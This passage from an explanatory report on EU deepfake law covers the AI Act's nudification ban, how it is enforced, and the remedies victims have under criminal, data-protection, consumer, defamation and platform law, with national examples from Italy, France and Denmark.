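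Fake nudes harm people through humiliation and loss of control, which Article 5(1)(a) was not written to address, so the EU needed a separate ban. The person in the picture usually knows that it is fake, and viewers need not make any decision because of it. The separate ban, in points (ba) and (bb), requires neither deception nor proof of harm.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking any of these prohibitions is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is again the lower of the two figures, so a nudification company with a turnover of €5 million risks a fine of at most €350,000. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that small mid-caps, which are companies just above medium size, get the lower limit for breaches of the machine-readable marking rule but not for breaches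 of the nudification ban. Authorities can also order a provider to withdraw a system from the market, which may worry a nudification company more than the fine.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or when the system is built into a very large platform. It would normally supervise Grok on both grounds, since xAI develops the model and the chatbot and owns X. National authorities will have to handle most of the small websites.

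Some EU countries may not be ready to enforce the ban. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so. Belgium plans to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but its parliament has not yet passed the necessary law or set a date for the vote.

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine or formal decision under the new prohibitions. On 2 December the European Commission used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, to ask Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta how they prevent nudification apps from spreading through their services. People can complain to the authorities or go to court, and the AI Office has an online complaint tool for the systems it supervises.

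Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main effort to comply seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. At least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

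The reporters tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This is good evidence that the sites work, but it does not prove a breach, because the woman did not exist and the ban protects only identifiable people. A site could in theory have blocked a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose.

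## Fraud, abuse and stolen likeness: deepfakes that other laws forbid

The AI Act's ban on nudification systems targets the companies behind the tools. Someone who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online usually has more urgent concerns, such as getting it removed and holding the person who posted it responsible. She has to rely on other laws for both, and those laws also cover many harmful non-sexual deepfakes.

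### What a label changes

Meeting the AI Act's transparency duties does not make a use of AI lawful (recital 137). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), when someone reports a deepfake as illegal, the platform should therefore judge it only against the law it may break, such as criminal or trade mark law, and disregard any label disclosing that it is a deepfake.

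The reverse is also true: a missing label does not turn an honest advert into fraud.

A label can still matter indirectly. Some offences require deception, which an obvious label may prevent. France includes labelling in the definition of one criminal offence, so a label can determine whether a deepfake is a crime there.

### A sexual video of a former partner

Suppose a man uses an app to make a sexual deepfake video of his former girlfriend and posts it on a public forum. As a private user, he has no duties under the AI Act, although the app's provider may be breaking the ban. His liability depends mainly on national criminal law. Directive (EU) 2024/1385 on violence against women and domestic violence will make those national laws more similar.

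A directive obliges member states to create the crimes in their own law. The deadline for this one is 14 June 2027, according to *Deepfake laws around the world*, an index kept by the voice-AI company Resemble AI. Until a country acts, its prosecutors must use existing offences. Some countries already punish the sharing of intimate images specifically, while others rely on general privacy or defamation law.

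Article 5 of the directive requires countries to punish a person who intentionally shares a sexual deepfake if all of these conditions are met:

- The person produced or altered the material and then made it accessible to the public online or by similar means.
- The material makes it look as though someone is engaged in sexually explicit activities.
- The person depicted did not consent.
- The conduct is likely to cause that person serious harm.

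The man on the forum fits this description. National law must set the maximum prison sentence for the offence at one year or more. Threatening to publish such a video in order to coerce someone is itself an offence.

The conditions leave several gaps. They do not cover making the video and keeping it, and they probably do not cover sending it to one friend, because the material has to reach "the public". Someone who only forwards another person's fake has not produced it. A fake nude may not show "sexually explicit activities", and the AI Act's ban on nudification systems is wider in this respect.

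Countries can close these gaps themselves, because the directive sets a minimum level of protection, according to the Council of Europe's short summary, *Directive (EU) 2024/1385 of 14 May 2024 on combating violence against women*. The summary also notes that the directive applies to victims of any gender, so a man whose former partner posts a fake of him has the same rights as a woman.

Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), victims should have access to their rights before, during and for an appropriate time after criminal proceedings. Authorities should also consider any previous relationship with the offender when they assess the risk of retaliation. Countries must let authorities order online services to remove the material or block access to it.

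The woman can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It protects living people who are identifiable in a deepfake, even though what the deepfake shows is false. The GDPR's exemption for private use is narrower in practice than the AI Act's. In the 2003 case *Lindqvist*, the Court of Justice held that the exemption does not cover someone who publishes other people's data on the open internet. The GDPR therefore applies to the man even though the AI Act does not. She can demand the video's erasure, complain to the data protection authority and sue him for compensation, including for distress.

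If someone runs a business making such videos, the AI Act and criminal law can apply to the same conduct. The European Union allows for this in the recitals of the July amendment, but requires countries to respect the rule against trying or punishing a person twice for the same offence. That rule matters if a country's penalties for breaking the AI Act are criminal in nature.

### When the person depicted is a child

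The law is much stricter if a sexual deepfake depicts someone under 18. Directive 2011/93/EU on child sexual abuse covers "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs if made for primarily sexual purposes. Possession alone is an offence, and national law must set a maximum sentence of at least one year for possession, two years for distribution and three for production.

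A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, and keeps it without showing anyone, may therefore commit a crime, even though the directive on violence against women does not require countries to criminalise this. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how the two directives fit together when sexual images show minors. They are difficult to reconcile because the directive on violence against women depends on consent, while the other mostly disregards it because the person shown is a child.

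Even here, countries can choose not to punish someone who makes and keeps realistic synthetic images purely for private use, provided that they were made without real abuse material and there is no risk of distribution. The same private image can therefore be criminal in one country and not in another.

The Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in February 2024, partly to deal more clearly with AI-made material. Parliament's position of June 2025 would also criminalise AI systems designed primarily for child sexual abuse. The Digital Omnibus on AI still refers to the 2011 directive, so the replacement had apparently not taken effect by July 2026.

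### A celebrity's face in a fraudulent advert

A typical deepfake scam advert shows a well-known television presenter recommending an investment that does not exist, and people who respond lose their money. The fraudster probably also breaks the disclosure duty, since this is a professional use of AI, but fraud is the more serious offence. It is a crime throughout the EU, with or without AI. In France, for example, the standard maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

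The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also forbids traders from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect their decisions, including by falsely suggesting that someone endorses a product. Misled consumers can claim compensation and, where appropriate, end the contract. These rules work well against a real supplement company that faked a doctor's recommendation, but are of little use against a fraudster nobody can identify or find.

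Gabor, in *Labelling Deepfakes under EU Law*, argues that consumer law and Directive 2006/114/EC on misleading and comparative advertising can each require a label. A company could then have to disclose that an image is synthetic even if the image fell outside the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. Gabor gives the example of an invented police officer in a "grandparent scam", who would fall outside the definition if its term "existing persons" were read strictly. The Commission reads the term broadly, so the argument matters mainly if the Court of Justice reads it strictly.

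Labelling a deepfake is not enough to comply with consumer law. A supplement advert labelled "AI-generated" is still misleading if it leads people to believe that a real doctor recommends the product, because the label only discloses how the company made the pictures, not that the endorsement is false.

The presenter has separate claims. National laws protect people's images and voices to varying degrees, and she can usually ask a court to stop the advert and award damages. In Germany she can also claim the licence fee she would normally have charged. The GDPR gives her a right to erasure, and whoever owns the original footage may have a copyright claim. As the European Commission points out, a company making a deepfake of a living person needs a legal basis for using that person's data and must normally inform them; a fraudster will have no legal basis and will not have informed her.

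People who lose money to a deepfake scam will often ask their bank to refund them. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on payment rules that would give refunds to customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but that refund would not cover people deceived by a deepfake of a presenter.

### A labelled video that defames a politician

A campaign group might publish a realistic video of a mayor accepting a bribe that never happened. If the words "AI-generated" stay on the screen throughout, the group has met its disclosure duty.

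Whether the group has defamed the mayor depends on national law and on what viewers understand the video to mean. If they take it as an accusation that she is corrupt, the label does not help the group much, because viewers can know that the footage is artificial and still believe the accusation. The group has a much stronger defence if viewers take the video as an exaggerated comment on donations that she did accept. Since *Lingens v. Austria* in 1986, the European Court of Human Rights has held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private individuals, and that courts must not require proof of a value judgement as they would for a statement of fact.

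The mayor can generally seek damages and an order to stop publication, and in some countries she can also start or request a prosecution. The rules vary considerably between countries. In France, defaming a public official over their official duties carries a fine of up to €45,000, but she normally has only three months from publication to act. Shortly before a national or European election, a French judge can order measures within 48 hours against false claims that someone is spreading deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means.

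Data protection law is less useful to her than to the woman in the sexual video. The GDPR requires countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and their exemptions for journalism, art and literature differ. A group that presents the video of her as political commentary may be able to rely on one of these exemptions.

The mayor may get further with the platform. In a 2019 case brought by the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek over an insulting Facebook post, the Court of Justice held that EU law allows a national court to order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content, and equivalent versions if the host can find them without making its own legal assessment. Such an order could cover re-uploads of the bribery video without a new lawsuit for each one.

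### Getting copies removed

All three victims can use Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. The notice should explain why the content is illegal and where it is. The host must decide promptly and carefully and tell the victim the result. If the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the host can no longer claim that it did not know, and may become liable if it leaves the content online.

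Other EU laws and national law, not the DSA, determine which deepfakes are illegal, so the same notice can succeed in one country and fail in another. The sexual video is the easiest to report because the person depicted can say she did not consent. The political video is the hardest because a moderator cannot easily tell whether the accusation is false or whether a court would treat the video as satire.

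Notices prompt very few of the actions platforms report. In the EU database of moderation decisions, Sekwenz found that platforms had taken about 98% of the recorded actions on synthetic media on their own initiative. A notice may still help a particular victim, but platforms' own detection systems matter more for the total number of actions.

The Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia*, a judgment of December 2025. Someone had placed a false advert on a Romanian marketplace site, using a woman's photographs and telephone number to present her as offering sexual services. The operator removed it quickly, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator was itself responsible under the GDPR and had to check adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. How far this ruling extends to social networks is disputed. If it covers them, they will not always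 be able to wait for a notice before acting.

Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable measures against them. Platforms that mark deepfakes can also mark fakes made without AI, which the AI Act's label does not cover. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

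The Commission's investigation of X shows how these duties work. On 26 January 2026, after Grok had posted sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before making Grok's functions available in the EU. Those risks included manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material. Opening the investigation does not establish that X breached its duties. The Commission also extended an older investigation into the system that recommends posts to users.

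The January case is separate from the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X in December 2025. That fine concerned the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks, shortcomings in its advertising archive and barriers to researchers' access to data, not sexual deepfakes. The archive is still relevant to fraud, because a complete one lets investigators look up who paid for an advert.

Neither case decides whether a particular image is illegal, and the fines do not go to victims. A woman shown undressed in an image made by Grok still has to report the image, complain to a data protection authority or sue. In February 2026 Ireland's data protection authority opened its own GDPR inquiry into X over Grok's images.

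### Italy, France and Denmark

Many of these cases fall under national law, which varies widely. Italy and France already have criminal offences for deepfakes, while Denmark is considering a new right for people to control imitations of themselves.

| Law | What it covers | Penalty | Effect of a clear label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 612-quater | AI-faked images, video or voices that could deceive, spread without consent and causing unjust harm | One to five years in prison | Probably a defence |
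| France, Article 226-8 | A montage or AI-generated content using a person's image or words, shared without consent | Up to one year and €15,000, or two years and €45,000 if shared online | A defence |
| France, Article 226-8-1 | The same, if the content is sexual | Up to two years and €60,000, or three years and €75,000 if shared online | None |
| Denmark, bill of October 2026 | Realistic digital imitations of a person, shared without consent | The central aim is removal | Not decisive in itself |

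Italy's offence has been in force since October 2025. It covers more than sexual material, so it can apply to the presenter's cloned voice as well as the former girlfriend's video. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but they can act without one in some cases, such as when the victim is a public authority attacked because of its functions. The same law allows heavier sentences for other crimes if the offender used AI as an insidious means of committing them, which could apply to the investment fraud.

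France punished undisclosed montages long before generative AI, and a 2024 law extended the offence, Article 226-8, to AI-generated content. The article does not apply if the content is obviously artificial or if the person sharing it says that it is. The campaign group's labelled video is therefore lawful under this article, although it may still be defamatory. French law also covers showing the content to just one person, so a man who sends a fake sexual video to one friend can be punished there, even though the EU directive probably does not require this.

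Denmark's proposal has attracted the most attention, partly because it uses copyright law. The Danish Ministry of Culture, which wanted to protect both the general public and performing artists, said nine parties backed the underlying agreement. The planned start date has slipped repeatedly. *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025) gave it as 31 March 2026, and the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) expected July. In between, Denmark had to notify the Commission of the draft, and the Commission issued comments on 3 February (IP Helpdesk, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, 2026).

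The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, finally introduced the bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at New Year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), "Culture minister wants to ban sharing AI copies of people". The right therefore does not apply yet.

The bill would forbid people to share realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Performers would also get a right against imitations of their performances, which in the version that Teilmann-Lock describes lasts for 50 years after their death. The main practical benefit is probably that the bill would help people report deepfakes under the DSA. EPRS explains that someone who reports content under Article 16 has to show why it is illegal, and a specific right to one's likeness would make that easier. The presenter, for instance, could point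 to the imitation without first proving fraud.

Satire is the most difficult exception. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the content is misinformation that seriously endangers others. A question to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the papers of the Danish parliament's culture committee, includes an objection from the think tank Justitia that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law, so the limit could discourage legitimate satire. The minister was also asked whether the government has documented any case in which deepfakes threatened Danish democracy.

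Stampe told B.T. that the courts would have to draw the line and that this would be difficult. Someone had turned one of her photographs into a video in which she appeared to speak, and she found it intrusive even though such a video might end with the word "satire" or appear on a satirical page. The mayor in the bribery video could make the same complaint, and a Danish court would have to decide whether the group was criticising her or using satire as an excuse.

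The choice of copyright law is also disputed. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) critically examines the decision to protect people's features through intellectual property. Copyright fits platforms' existing removal procedures, but it mainly protects works and performances that people can license. A face is not a work, and most people who object to a deepfake want to protect their dignity rather than their ability to sell their image.

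None of these laws bans deepfakes in general. Denmark's comes closest because it would not require sexual content or fraud, but it covers only sharing and exempts satire. All three countries' laws protect people who are imitated, so they don't cover a realistic fake of a damaged bridge that shows no real person.

The differences matter most for the labelled political video. Like the French offence, the Italian one probably does not cover it, since viewers are unlikely to think the footage is genuine. The mayor could still object to the imitation under the Danish bill. The 2027 deadline should narrow the gaps between most countries on sexual deepfakes. Denmark is the exception, because its opt-out from EU criminal law means that neither directive binds it.
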